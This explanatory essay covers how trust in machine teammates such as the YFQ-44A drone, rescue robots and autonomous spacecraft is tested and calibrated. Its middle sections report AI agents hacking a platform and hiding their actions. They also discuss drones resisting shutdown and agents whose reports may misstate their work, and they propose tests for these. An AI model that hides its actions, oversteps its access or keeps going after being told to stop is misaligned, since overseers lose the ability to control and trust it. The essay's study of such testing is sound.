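# Test and evaluation for trust in machine teammates

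## What trust in a machine means and what testing can do for it

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the planned gathering and judging of evidence about whether a system works and whether people can use it for its purpose. Engineers have long done it for aircraft, radars and engines. For most of that time they were testing tools, where a person chose the goal and told the tool what to do. Armed forces, space agencies and firms now also want machines that work more like partners. A partner takes a goal from a person, works out the steps, and adapts its actions to what the people around it are doing. People who work with such a machine give up control over the details and have to judge how far to trust it.

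The US Air Force put one pilot in that position in early October 2026. From an F-22 fighter, the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril. The Air Force calls such drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) and intends them to fly beside crewed fighters. Software aboard the drone carried out the directives in a series of manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Crewed fighters had flown beside these drones during the summer but had not commanded them.

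Suppose a pilot directs a drone to find out what an unidentified aircraft is doing. The pilot can follow the drone turn by turn on a screen, in which case the drone has only added to the pilot's work, or concentrate on the F-22 and learn afterwards whether the drone did what the pilot meant. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 of these drones by 2032, and that past proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. The choice gets harder with more drones, because a pilot probably could not follow eight of them turn by turn while flying a fighter.

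### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In a widely used 2004 definition, the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) opens its chapter on trust with the same words. Both conditions are necessary, because a pilot who could predict every turn a drone would make, or who would lose nothing if it went wrong, would not need to trust it.

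In *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for military testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) count more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and propose their own: a person who trusts gives another agent power over some of their goals, believing that they could not have done better alone. This definition makes explicit the transfer of power that Lee and See leave implicit, but its last condition is probably too strict. The National Academies committee quotes the researchers Erin Chiou and John Lee, who point out that relying on automation can make sense even when it does a task worse than the person would, because it frees the person for something more important. For example, an F-22 pilot might be able to fly the drone better than its software does and still be right to leave the flying to the software.

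Trust is a person's attitude toward a machine, while trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves that trust for a given task, setting and level of risk. The same drone could be trustworthy for holding formation in clear weather and untrustworthy for picking out targets on a crowded road, so a tester who calls a system trustworthy has to specify the task and conditions. Razin and Alexander suggest checking whether the system can meet the goals of its designer, operator and commander when deployed correctly, and whether its intended operators can deploy it correctly. A machine that performs well for its engineers but confuses its intended operators is not trustworthy in this sense.

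Reliance is what a person does with the machine, whether they accept its output, leave it in control, or take over. Trust is only one influence on reliance. According to the National Academies committee's summary of Lee and See, trust combines with people's confidence in their own skill to form an intention, and workload and task demands then help determine what they do. A pilot may therefore leave a drone alone because they trust it or because they have no attention to spare. Trevithick reports that Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference in December 2026 that the mental load on operators in general was "literally overwhelming". Evaluators who measure trust by how rarely pilots intervene could mistake such overload for trust.

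### Capability, integrity and benevolence

Razin and Alexander divide the grounds for trusting a machine into three kinds. One is capability, the expectation that the machine is competent, for example that a drone can fly a manoeuvre, keep its distance and find what the pilot sent it to find.

Integrity is the expectation that the machine will follow the same norms, laws and ethics as the person. For an armed drone, this largely means not firing without permission. When a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force stressed that humans had kept oversight of weapon release.

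Razin and Alexander use "benevolence" to mean that a machine supports the particular goal a person has entrusted to it, and sometimes the person's welfare more generally. A drone that skillfully chases an enemy aircraft but leaves the F-22 unguarded is capable and may have broken no rule, but it is not serving the pilot's goal. They add that whatever model of the mission a system can form is as much its creators' as its own, so trust in its benevolence is partly trust in the people who built it.

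Success rates mainly measure capability. Razin and Alexander give the example of a system that performs a task with 93 per cent accuracy, but the task is not the one the operator thinks it is performing, or not the one the operator needs. More trials of the same kind would only make the 93 per cent estimate more precise. To find the mismatch, testers have to ask the operator what the system is for.

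### Why the aim is calibration

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's trustworthiness. Overtrust exceeds that level, and undertrust falls short of it. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes undertrust as a waste because people leave a capable system unused and lose time. Overtrust leads people to rely on a system that is limited or that nobody has tested properly.

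Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study of overtrust with 25 pilots. An automated alert warned of an engine fire while every other engine reading stayed normal, and all 25 pilots shut the engine down. The same pilots missed 55 per cent of the errors that triggered no alert, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice the automation's failures. A fire warning is about as compelling as an alert can be, so the unanimous result is probably near the upper end of how far pilots overtrust alerts. Konaev and colleagues also caution that most such research concerns older automation that follows scripted rules, and that machine learning could either increase or decrease trust.

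If people already trust this readily, a test programme that set out to raise trust could do harm. Vendors still have reason to raise it. Razin and Alexander give the example of Tesla, which in early 2022 was the company people most trusted to develop safe autonomous vehicles, while its cars accounted for 91 per cent of self-driving-related crashes. They argue that Tesla appears to have maximised trust without calibrating it, perhaps because calibration would have reduced its sales. The crash figure is weak evidence for this, because Tesla had far more cars with such features on the road than its rivals did, and a crash count does not measure what drivers believed. Razin and Alexander say that Tesla's popularity does not fully explain the figure, but they do not separate its effect from that of miscalibrated trust.

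The argument about incentives does not depend on the crash figure. A vendor gains from extra trust, warranted or not, at least until something fails. A tester's job is to find out how much trust the evidence warrants, and a tester who lowers confidence in a poor system has done that job well. Testers are not fully independent of vendors, however, since they rarely get access to a system's code and model parameters, as Razin and Alexander note. Senior leaders are not neutral either. Under pressure for a programme to succeed, they often respond to repeated failures by committing more resources to it.

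Operators' expectations affect how much they trust a machine. Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that automation will perform almost flawlessly, combined with very little willingness to forgive errors. According to Konaev and colleagues, users with this schema tend to start with high trust, then rate the system as less reliable than it is after the first error violates their expectations. The same person can therefore overtrust a machine at first and undertrust it later, even though the machine has not changed. Razin and Alexander describe a related effect called contagion, in which a failure in one function lowers trust in unrelated functions.

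Razin and Alexander also cite experiments in which people were more forgiving, following robots out of buildings in simulated emergencies after seeing those robots make serious mistakes. Stress may explain some of the difference. Konaev and colleagues report that people in emergencies or juggling several tasks tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. If so, a crew's trust in a machine during a calm demonstration is a poor guide to how much they will trust it in combat.

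Razin and Alexander call it a myth that making a machine more transparent, a common proposal, automatically leads people to trust it. Accurately showing a bad system's performance should lower trust, and explanations can confuse operators or add to their workload. Research also suggests that the mere appearance of transparency can reassure users, whether or not the explanation is accurate, unless they are highly motivated to study it.

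The National Academies committee cites conflicting findings on whether well-calibrated trust improves results. One explanation is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine perform well and badly on the same cases. If a pilot and a drone both misread the same kind of radar return, knowing that the drone is unreliable there does not help the pilot, who would make the same mistake after taking over. Testers therefore have to measure how the pair performs as well as how closely the person's trust matches the machine's reliability.

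### Who has to be convinced, and when

The two main kinds of military testing are developmental testing, in which engineers test a system while its design is still taking shape, and operational testing, in which typical users work with it under realistic conditions. The drone programme's developmental testing entered a new phase in February 2026 as the U.S. Air Force worked on integrating weapons. 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, lists among the participants in the October flight the 412th Test Wing, which does developmental work; the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron, an operational test unit; and the Experimental Operations Unit, whose airmen work out how crews would use the drones.

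These people need different things from a test. A designer needs to know when and why the system fails, while there is still time to change it. A developmental tester may need to look closely at the algorithms. An operational tester has to find out whether ordinary crews can do the job with the system and, Razin and Alexander add, whether they trust it more or less than it deserves. An operator needs to know what the system will do and when, more than exactly how it works. A commander has to believe that the system will serve the mission without endangering friendly forces or civilians. An analysis of a neural network's internals might therefore satisfy the developmental tester but be of no use to the operator.

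Razin and Alexander think developmental testing can establish "to some extent" that a system performs well enough. Citing Lee and See, they say users do not come to trust a system that performs below a threshold of 70 to 85 per cent, depending on the task. Engineers can check whether a system meets that threshold without pilots, but not whether pilots will rely on it at the right moments, so Razin and Alexander hold that operational testing must include the system's operators. The sessions also have to last long enough for trust to form, because one afternoon with a new drone mostly reveals what the pilot expected beforehand.

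### Too little tested to be trusted

All this takes flying time, and a commander wants evidence before granting it. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "trust gap". People trust the systems too little to allow much testing, and without more testing they have too little reason to trust them. The gap is especially hard to close for spacecraft, because a faulty controller can end a mission or cause a collision whose debris threatens other satellites.

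One option is to seek permission for limited, lower-risk uses first. Early experiments with AI control in orbit dealt mostly with attitude, the direction a satellite points. A mistake can turn the solar panels or antennas the wrong way, but Hobbs and colleagues consider that risk manageable compared with the risks of letting the software move the satellite from place to place. The Air Force similarly flew fighters beside the drones before letting a pilot command one. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute predicts the same approach for the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that has already refuelled a Navy fighter in flight. It would start with narrow jobs and move on to harder assessments.

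Simulation is the other option, since engineers can run tests there that no commander would permit in the air. But someone then has to trust the simulator. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a controller trained in a simplified simulation may fail on real hardware because of sensor noise, actuator limits or forces that the model left out. Razin and Alexander say that a crude physical model may be enough to test many of a system's decisions and try out ways of working with it, provided that testers have validated the simulation for that purpose.

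### Evidence about the machine, experience for the operator

Testing produces evidence about the machine and gives operators experience, from which they learn when to rely on it. The evidence and the experience often come from different activities. Ten thousand simulated flights overnight can reveal a great deal about how the software fails without teaching pilots anything. Ten good sorties can change a pilot's mind, but they are weak evidence of reliability. If each sortie is an independent trial under the same conditions, a drone that completes ten without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Bringing that bound below 1 per cent would take 299 flawless sorties in a row, which is more than most pilots will fly before making up their minds.

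Practitioners emphasize different ways for operators to get this experience. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's view that simulations and exercises will be key. Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a Navy tactics instructor, says that aviators must be able to trust a drone wingman as much as a human one, and the headline of TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* adds that they need to gain this trust "By Actually Flying With Them". The two views are compatible if operators start in simulators. The Air Force has also begun to involve operators earlier in flight testing. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise in which airmen from that unit flew YFQ-44A sorties alongside the 412th Test Wing, so that the same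 flights could serve both the engineers and the people working out tactics.

More flying does not by itself improve pilots' judgement. In the fire-alert study, experienced pilots were worse than less experienced ones at catching the automation's failures. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that training can either reduce complacency or, by making people familiar with a system, lead them to rely on it too much. Crews get no practice in noticing trouble when their flights go smoothly. Razin and Alexander recommend that trainers tell operators the system's limits, start with small or low-risk tasks, and hand over functions one at a time, using simulators to control the pressure. They have in mind the Patriot air-defence crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after being trained to trust the system and not to question it.

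## What separates an assistive machine from a teammate

Trainers who hand functions to a machine one at a time eventually reach a point where it does more than perform them. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, tried to locate that point for testers. An assistive machine is what Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) describe as a tool in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*. It handles inputs but not goals, needs direct instruction before it acts, and completes only the functions assigned to it. A machine teammate pursues the same goal as its human partners, affects the current state of the problem, and coordinates its actions with theirs. A team must meet all three of these conditions.

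### A rescue team and its near misses

Wojton and colleagues illustrate teamwork with a rescue at a collapsed building. A drone searches for survivors from above and alerts a ground robot when it finds one. The robot pulls the survivor out of the rubble and takes them to a human medic. All three share the goal of getting injured people treated, each changes the situation, and each has to coordinate with the others. The robot cannot start digging until the drone finds someone, and the medic has nobody to treat until the robot brings a survivor.

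Other ways of using people and machines on the same mission do not meet the conditions. A human or a machine searching a conflict zone alone is not a team. The case is harder to judge when a human searches one section of the zone and a machine searches the other. Both are there to rescue people and both change the situation, but neither adjusts to what the other does, so a machine that finishes early will not cross over to help.

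Coordination is therefore the main requirement that separates a teammate from an assistive machine. The requirement of "affecting the current state" excludes far fewer machines. The rescue drone doesn't move rubble or touch survivors. It only changes the information available to the robot and the medic, and if that counts as affecting the current state, a smoke alarm meets the requirement too.

The shared-goal condition needs interpreting too. Blaha and Morris (2023), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, write in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?* that it is "hard to argue" that machine learning has any goals beyond those of its designer or user. Testers can get around this by judging behaviour. For practical purposes, a machine meets the condition if it changes its methods when circumstances change and the new methods still serve its partners' goal.

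A teammate also causes problems that a tool does not. Wojton and colleagues warn that machines may direct communications within the team, give themselves tasks, and implicitly give tasks to people. In the collapsed building, the drone's search order largely determines the order in which survivors reach the medic. If it searches the easiest rooms first, the most badly injured people may come out last, even though nobody put the drone in charge of triage.

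### Other places to draw the line

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report, starts from research on human teams, whose members share a goal, have assigned roles and need one another's work. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but none of them shares the soldier's understanding of the situation. The chapter also excludes groups of people who each report to a superior officer and get separate orders back. By that standard, four drones that take commands from one pilot but don't interact with one another are not a team among themselves, even if each follows its commands well.

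The committee does not require a machine to do its job the way a person would. The response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, brought together military and police personnel, trained search dogs and uncrewed aircraft. A dog and a drone can both fill the role of searcher without using the cues a human would.

Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* quotes a more intellectual definition, under which machine teammates draw inferences, test assumptions, debate propositions and propose solutions to unstructured problems. The rescue drone would fit this definition poorly because it cannot debate, while a chatbot that debates a plan with its user would fit it well even if it never acted on the plan. The definition suits machines that advise people, whereas Wojton and colleagues' conditions suit machines that work in the field.

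Whether even a familiar machine counts as a teammate depends on the definition. Brookings counts airline autopilots as early human-machine teaming, along with MAGIC CARPET, a landing aid for US Navy carrier pilots. The pilot maintains the flight path while the computer makes hundreds of small adjustments, which cuts the pilot's corrections to single digits. By Wojton and colleagues' conditions, MAGIC CARPET is probably an assistive machine, because it performs one function extremely well and has no part in planning the approach.

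Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use the autopilot as their example of a tool. A pilot sets its heading and altitude much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. They argue that the same pilot would balk at a dangerous mission on which a drone replaced a trusted human wingman, although the pilot's life depends on both machines. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot is doing, but has to believe that the wingman will help when needed.

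Lyons and colleagues list five requirements for a human-autonomy team. The machine must have a high degree of agency, meaning the capability and authority to act. It must communicate, and its messages must let people understand what it intends to do. Human and machine also need a shared mental model (compatible pictures of the task, the team's strengths and who does what), and their work must be interdependent. Most of these are requirements for coordination. A drone that silently changes course to help its partner may be coordinating by Wojton and colleagues' standard, but it would not meet Lyons and colleagues' requirements.

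### Machines that people see as teammates

Whether a machine is a teammate can also depend on the person using it. Lyons and colleagues describe Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons's 2018 model of "teammate-likeness", the extent to which an operator perceives a machine as a partner "rather than simply an instrumental tool". It depends on six perceptions: agency, benevolence, interdependence, rich communication, synchrony with the person, and a focus on the team.

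The early evidence for this model is modest. In one study, workers answered questions about technologies they considered intelligent, and about a third called theirs a teammate. The six factors were prominent in their reasons. In a later study, people read descriptions of technologies that scored high or low on the factors. Interdependence, rich communication and team focus were each associated with stronger commitment to the technology. But these participants only read about the technologies, and they might feel differently after working with them for a week.

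Blaha and Morris report a much larger survey, which Blaha ran with other colleagues. More than 1,100 users of commercial smart technology rated how important each of 116 characteristics was for a technology they knew to be a good teammate. The researchers took the characteristics from the literature on human-machine teams and used statistical analysis to sort them into seven groups. Users rated the group covering reliability, competence and communication highest, with a median of 5.90 on a scale from 1 to 7. Common goals, help with thinking, predictability, division of labour and transparency followed. Human-like relationship building came last, at 4.47.

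Users mostly wanted a machine that does its job and keeps them informed. But people who cared more about human-like relationships were more inclined to see smart technology as a teammate, as were people with a stronger perfect automation schema. Blaha and Morris recommend teaching such users that machine-learning systems make mistakes. When an operator calls a drone a teammate, testers should therefore consider that the label may reflect the operator's attitudes more than the drone itself.

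The ratings come from consumers, for whom a mistake usually does little harm, and they measure what people say they value. Some of the wishes also conflict. For example, respondents rated one statement that a good teammate never does anything unexpected and another that it can take the initiative to start or finish tasks. A machine can satisfy both only if its partner understands it well enough to expect the initiative.

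### Autonomy and capability are separate matters

Being autonomous is different from being a teammate, though people often treat the two as points on one scale, so that a machine with enough autonomy becomes a partner. The National Academies committee prefers to ask whom a machine is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into "safe mode" when it detects a fault is highly autonomous because it does not wait for permission, but it coordinates with nobody. A soldier who may fire only on an order has low autonomy for that action and is still a member of the squad.

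A machine's capability does not determine whether it is a teammate. Brookings notes that AI can make recommendations that help soldiers survive and still be no more than "a tool in a toolbox". A limited machine, however, can work closely with a person. *ESCAPE with PARTNER* (Marble, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a software partner built at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory for virtual escape rooms. It followed a script, and an experimenter sometimes had to help it along, but the puzzles required both partners to act and the exit opened only when both had reached it.

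Lyons and colleagues separate human-likeness from both autonomy and interdependence. Paro, a robotic baby seal that keeps people company, seems quite human-like to users but has little autonomy and does no joint work with them. Robots in a factory cell are highly interdependent with workers because they constantly pass parts back and forth, but workers don't need to think of them as people. An autonomous wingman would score high on all three. These placements are hypothesized, not measured, but they give testers a reason not to treat a friendly voice as evidence of teamwork.

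### Four machines against the three conditions

The conditions are easiest to judge on machines that differ in what they receive from people and what they do with it.

| Machine | Same goal | Affects the state | Coordinates with people | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ground-collision system | Only the fixed goal of missing the ground | Yes, it flies the aircraft | Barely | Assistive |
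| Drone on set waypoints | No, it has only a route | Yes, if people use its pictures | No | Assistive |
| Drone with a search goal | Yes, if it changes its route to serve the goal | Yes | Only if it adapts to its partners | Depends on coordination |
| Software agent that plans and reports its work | Usually, but its report is not proof | Yes, it changes files or sends messages | Only if people can reshape the work midway | Depends on coordination |

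A ground-collision system such as the one on the F-16 predicts the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives control back. It has great autonomy for a few seconds, and pilots can trust it with their lives, but it is not a teammate. It coordinates with the pilot in a limited way, by waiting until the last moment to avoid interfering, but it cannot adapt to the pilot's plan or help with anything else. The National Academies committee might classify it differently, since its list of ways to form human-AI teams includes a machine that limits human performance.

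The waypoint drone would fly past a survivor waving from a roof just off its route, although a casual observer might call it autonomous because no one steers it. A drone with the goal of finding survivors would turn toward the roof. If it only searches its area, lands and delivers a list, it is not yet a teammate, because the arrangement is the same as splitting the zone in two. It becomes a teammate when it reacts to the others, for example by moving its search because the robot is stuck on the far side of the building.

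The YFQ-44A that took directives from an F-22 in October 2026 was at least closer to the goal-driven drone than the waypoint drone. Whether it was a teammate depends on what it did when the F-22's pilot changed their own plans.

The same question arises when a manager asks a software agent to fix a fault in a program. The agent plans the repair, edits the code, runs the tests and writes a report. The manager receives the report too late to influence the repair. The agent would be coordinating if it noticed a colleague editing the same file, stopped, and agreed with them on who would change what.

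People can also trust an agent's reports only as far as the agent is honest. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to hide what they had done. Agents that hide their actions from people fail the coordination condition, however well they work with one another.

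### What "near-peer" adds

A "near-peer" machine is a teammate with goals and freedom to act close to those of a junior human colleague, still under human authority, though in military writing the term usually describes an adversary country whose forces nearly match one's own. Many machine teammates would not be near-peers. The rescue drone, for example, is a teammate even though it may only search and send alerts.

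Latitude is what an instruction leaves the machine to decide. A pilot who sends a near-peer drone to identify an aircraft would let it choose the altitude, the sensor and how close to go. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, similarly calls for models to use good judgment in situations that instructions do not explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. These two demands conflict whenever a model has to guess what a person would have wanted.

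Marble and colleagues add initiative, expecting robots to act at critical moments when the human is overloaded, in danger or too slow to react. Leader and follower would then switch roles as needed, with the robot taking over a plan and carrying it out. They call a robot a "collaborative peer" if it proposes alternative actions or acts when its partner cannot. The ground-collision system already acts when its partner cannot, so takeover alone seems too weak a test. A peer, even a junior one, should sometimes suggest a better plan, which this system never does.

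A near-peer should therefore be able to question its partner or try to redirect them. A drone might report that the aircraft it is chasing looks like a decoy and propose going back to guard the F-22. The strongest form of this would be declining an order. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey on autonomous weapons in which most respondents thought robots should be able to refuse orders that violate rules of engagement.

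The National Academies committee reports general agreement that a human should be in charge of a human-machine team, because people bear the legal and moral responsibility and work better when they stay engaged. It cites a NATO working group's view that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. For example, a drone that proposes a new plan two seconds before it must act doesn't give its pilot enough time to judge the plan or change it.

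Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for its own models, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Reuters reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. The draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The ranking continues an earlier policy of putting human control ahead of maximum capability, which Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*.

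Reece (2026), a blogger who liked the draft, read it as denying that AI will ever be humanity's equal. Microsoft also states that its AI is not conscious and rejects legal personhood and rights for models. These positions still allow for an AI that works as a near-peer, since a junior colleague's latitude does not depend on equal standing. However, the draft rules out a partner that keeps going after a person tells it to stop.

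A machine can, in principle, refuse an unlawful order and remain under human control. If a drone declines to fire but does not resist shutdown, people can still correct it, switch it off or use another weapon. Refusing to act is harder to distinguish from resisting control when doing nothing is itself dangerous, for example when a drone refuses to defend a crew under attack.

### Whether to call machines teammates

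The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to comparing machines to teammates. According to the National Academies committee, he doubts that designers can build machines that live up to the image of a perfect teammate, and he worries that users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as supertools, tele-bots and active appliances, which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people stay in control. The committee notes that others have made similar points, including Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass in 2007.

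Blaha and Morris describe a 1995 experiment by Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon that gives this worry some support. People who thought that their performance and a computer's were interdependent conformed more to the computer, thought better of the information it gave them and felt more open to its influence. This suggests that believing they are on a team with a machine can raise people's trust in it even when the machine is no more trustworthy.

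Critics can also object that calling a drone's error a teammate's mistake could obscure who is to blame. A human wingman who shoots down the wrong aircraft can face an investigation and a court martial. Court-martialing a drone would serve no purpose, so responsibility has to fall on the people who built it, approved it or sent it.

A pilot also has reason to trust a wingman because the wingman wants to get home as much as the pilot does. No drone can offer that reason, but people may still treat machines as if they had something at stake. In a study that Lyons and colleagues cite, participants rated a robot as more benevolent and honest when its stated intentions involved self-sacrifice, although a robot with nothing to lose could not make a sacrifice.

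The committee grants that the objections have merit, and it judged in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of being effective teammates. It still wants to keep the word because spelling out what a teammate must do gives designers a goal. It also expects machines to need more coordination as they become more capable, and researchers have already learned a good deal about coordination and mutual backup from human teams. The committee answers the claim that only humans can be teammates by pointing out that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals. It adds that calling a machine a teammate does not make it a person's equal in authority or responsibility.

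The animal comparison is a good answer to the claim that teammates must be human, but it does little to settle who is accountable for a machine. A military dog has a handler who is accountable for it. A drone needs someone in the same role, but it is harder to decide who that should be when the drone chooses its own route and a different organization wrote its software.

Lyons and colleagues offer a more practical defence of crediting a machine with good intentions. They argue that when a machine has great autonomy and its partner depends on it heavily, the partner must either give it that credit or spend the mission monitoring and second-guessing it. That may well be true of pilots with several drones, but it is also how overtrust starts, unless somebody has established beforehand that the drones deserve the credit.

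The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. The committee defends the metaphor for research and design, whereas Shneiderman worries about what users will believe. A programme could reasonably use "teammate" in its test plan and a plainer word in the operator's manual. It could also test whether the word matters by giving two groups of operators the same machine under different names and comparing how often each group accepts the machine's errors.

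### What a tester has to observe

Mission results cannot establish that a machine meets the conditions. Wojton and colleagues note that a team can succeed even when its machine performs badly, and they pair outcome measures with a catalogue of measures of how the team interacts. In an example from Brookings, a vision system picks the wrong building for an airstrike, but that building also happens to contain enemy fighters. The strike looks like a success, and the operators may never learn of the error.

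To check for a shared goal, testers have to create situations in which following the literal instruction would not achieve the goal. They might tell the rescue drone to search the north wing and then place a survivor's signal in the south wing. They might also make the goal temporarily unreachable. Brookings gives the example of a machine that cannot identify targets because of bad weather. It might switch to another procedure, or search forever because the trigger for its next step never comes. For a software agent, testers need to compare the agent's report with an independent record of what it changed.

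To tell whether the machine affects the state, testers need to compare what happens with and without it. For example, they can run the same rescue with the drone's alerts switched off. If survivors reach the medic just as quickly, the drone made no difference. Testers should also check whether anyone acted on the alerts, because a robot or medic ignoring good information suggests a fault in the team rather than in the drone.

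Testing coordination requires disturbing the drone's partners as well as its environment. Testers can disable the robot, move the medic or cut the radio link for a minute, then record whether the drone changes its plan, whom it informs and how long it takes. They should also log the order in which survivors arrive and how badly each is hurt, because comparing the two would reveal the drone's unofficial control over triage.

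Testers also need to observe how well the operator coordinates with the machine. They can pause an exercise and ask the operator what the machine will do next. Blaha and Morris cite a 2019 study in which people, after a session with a high-performing image classifier, correctly predicted its behaviour only 73 per cent of the time on average. An operator who mispredicts a drone that often will struggle to fit their own actions around it.

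A near-peer needs further trials of its judgement. Testers can mix sound orders with flawed ones and count the drone's objections to each, because a drone that queries every order is as little use as one that queries none. They then have to overrule some of the objections, including correct ones, and see whether the drone complies or at least stays open to correction. They should also order it to stop when it is about to complete a task. Under a rule like Microsoft's, a drone that finishes the task anyway fails the run.

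## Readiness scales and official requirements for granting trust

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence from trials like these is enough to let a crew use the machine. Engineers have long used numbered scales for such decisions. NASA introduced Technology Readiness Levels in the 1970s and settled on nine of them in the 1990s. At level 1, researchers have only observed the basic principles of a technology, and at level 9, the technology has worked on real missions.

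*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adapts that scale to spacecraft that make their own decisions, and contains the most explicit published rule for when a machine has earned trust. Hobbs and colleagues wrote it for a group that the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had formed in 2019. They thought the old levels fitted autonomy poorly. Engineers can weigh a thruster and measure its power draw, but the value of autonomous software depends on the decisions it makes, in circumstances that nobody can list in full. The old levels also assume a human controller who brings values and context to the job. That assumption fails when software takes over some of the controller's authority, so Hobbs and colleagues added a separate assessment of trust.

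### One axis for the machine and one for the people

The scale has two axes, each running from 1 to 9, for how ready the autonomy is and how far people trust it. Hobbs and colleagues call high trust in a system with low readiness overconfidence, and low trust in a system with high readiness underconfidence. Operators are overconfident if they are eager to use a docking controller that has only run in a crude simulation. They are underconfident if they still switch it off after it has passed every formal test, in which case the money spent on it has brought little benefit.

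The definitions link the two axes, although Hobbs and colleagues call them orthogonal. Trust level 7 requires an operator to judge the controller in orbit, and the controller doesn't reach orbit until about level 7 on the autonomy axis. Autonomy level 8 requires tests showing that operations teams understand the software well enough to direct it. A project that follows the definitions will therefore rarely land in either corner. The eager operators above could score no higher than 5 on trust, because they have only seen the controller in simulation. The trust axis records how far the formal judging has progressed, and operators may privately trust the machine much more or much less than the score suggests.

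### The nine trust levels

At most levels, somebody has to find the machine's performance both acceptable and understandable, which Hobbs and colleagues gloss as "traceable and logical".

| Trust level | Who judges | What they have to find | Error-prone conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The concept is acceptable | Not required |
| 2 | Designer | Performance on the task is understandable | Not required |
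| 3 | Tester | Performance is acceptable and understandable | Not required |
| 4 | Tester | The same, across multiple task conditions | Required |
| 5 | Operator | The same, in a simulated environment | Not required |
| 6 | Operator | The same, in a relevant environment | Not required |
| 7 | Operator | The same, in the operational environment | Not required |
| 8 | Operator | The same, across multiple task conditions | Required |
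| 9 | Whole community of operators | Universal acceptance and understanding across multiple task conditions | Required |

A "relevant" environment reproduces the features of the real one that matter. In the docking example below, it means the actual flight hardware.

Hobbs and colleagues want designers and testers to consult operators from the start, but they say operators must evaluate a machine directly before it can go beyond level 5. Designers and testers can find out whether the machine performs well, but not whether the people who will depend on it can follow what it does, and those people may apply a harsher standard. In one study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, a pilot said that a single mistake by the automation would probably make pilots turn it off. Pilots also accepted automation more readily when it flew the way they had learned to fly. The definition of level 5 already requires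 an operator's verdict, so in practice the rule requires an operator to give that verdict again outside the simulator.

As the last column of the table shows, an operator could judge a controller in a simulator, on flight hardware and in orbit, and not see it fail until level 8. An operator who expected near-perfect automation would probably then lose trust sharply. It seems safer to show operators the failures at level 5, where they do no harm.

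### A docking controller from level 1 to level 9

Each level on the autonomy axis has four strands. Assurance is how far tests have shown that the software performs correctly. Context is how mature the software's role is and how fully engineers have fitted it into the setting where it will work. Implementation is the state of the code. Operations is how well the developers have worked out how the software and its operators will interact.

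Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with a hypothetical "chaser" spacecraft that must approach and dock with a target. A neural network steers the chaser. The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards for good results.

At level 1 a company decides to build the system for servicing satellites. It has a method in mind, has considered some risks, and expects the software to offer operators a choice of courses of action, but nobody has written any code. By level 2 the company knows that the user will be an operator in a ground control room and that success will be measured by fuel and time. Researchers train a first version on a spacecraft modeled as a point mass, using simplified equations for its motion relative to the target. At level 3 the modeled spacecraft moves in three dimensions and can rotate. The engineers now see the need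 for run-time assurance, a separate monitor that can override the network, and operators tell them which settings operators might want to adjust.

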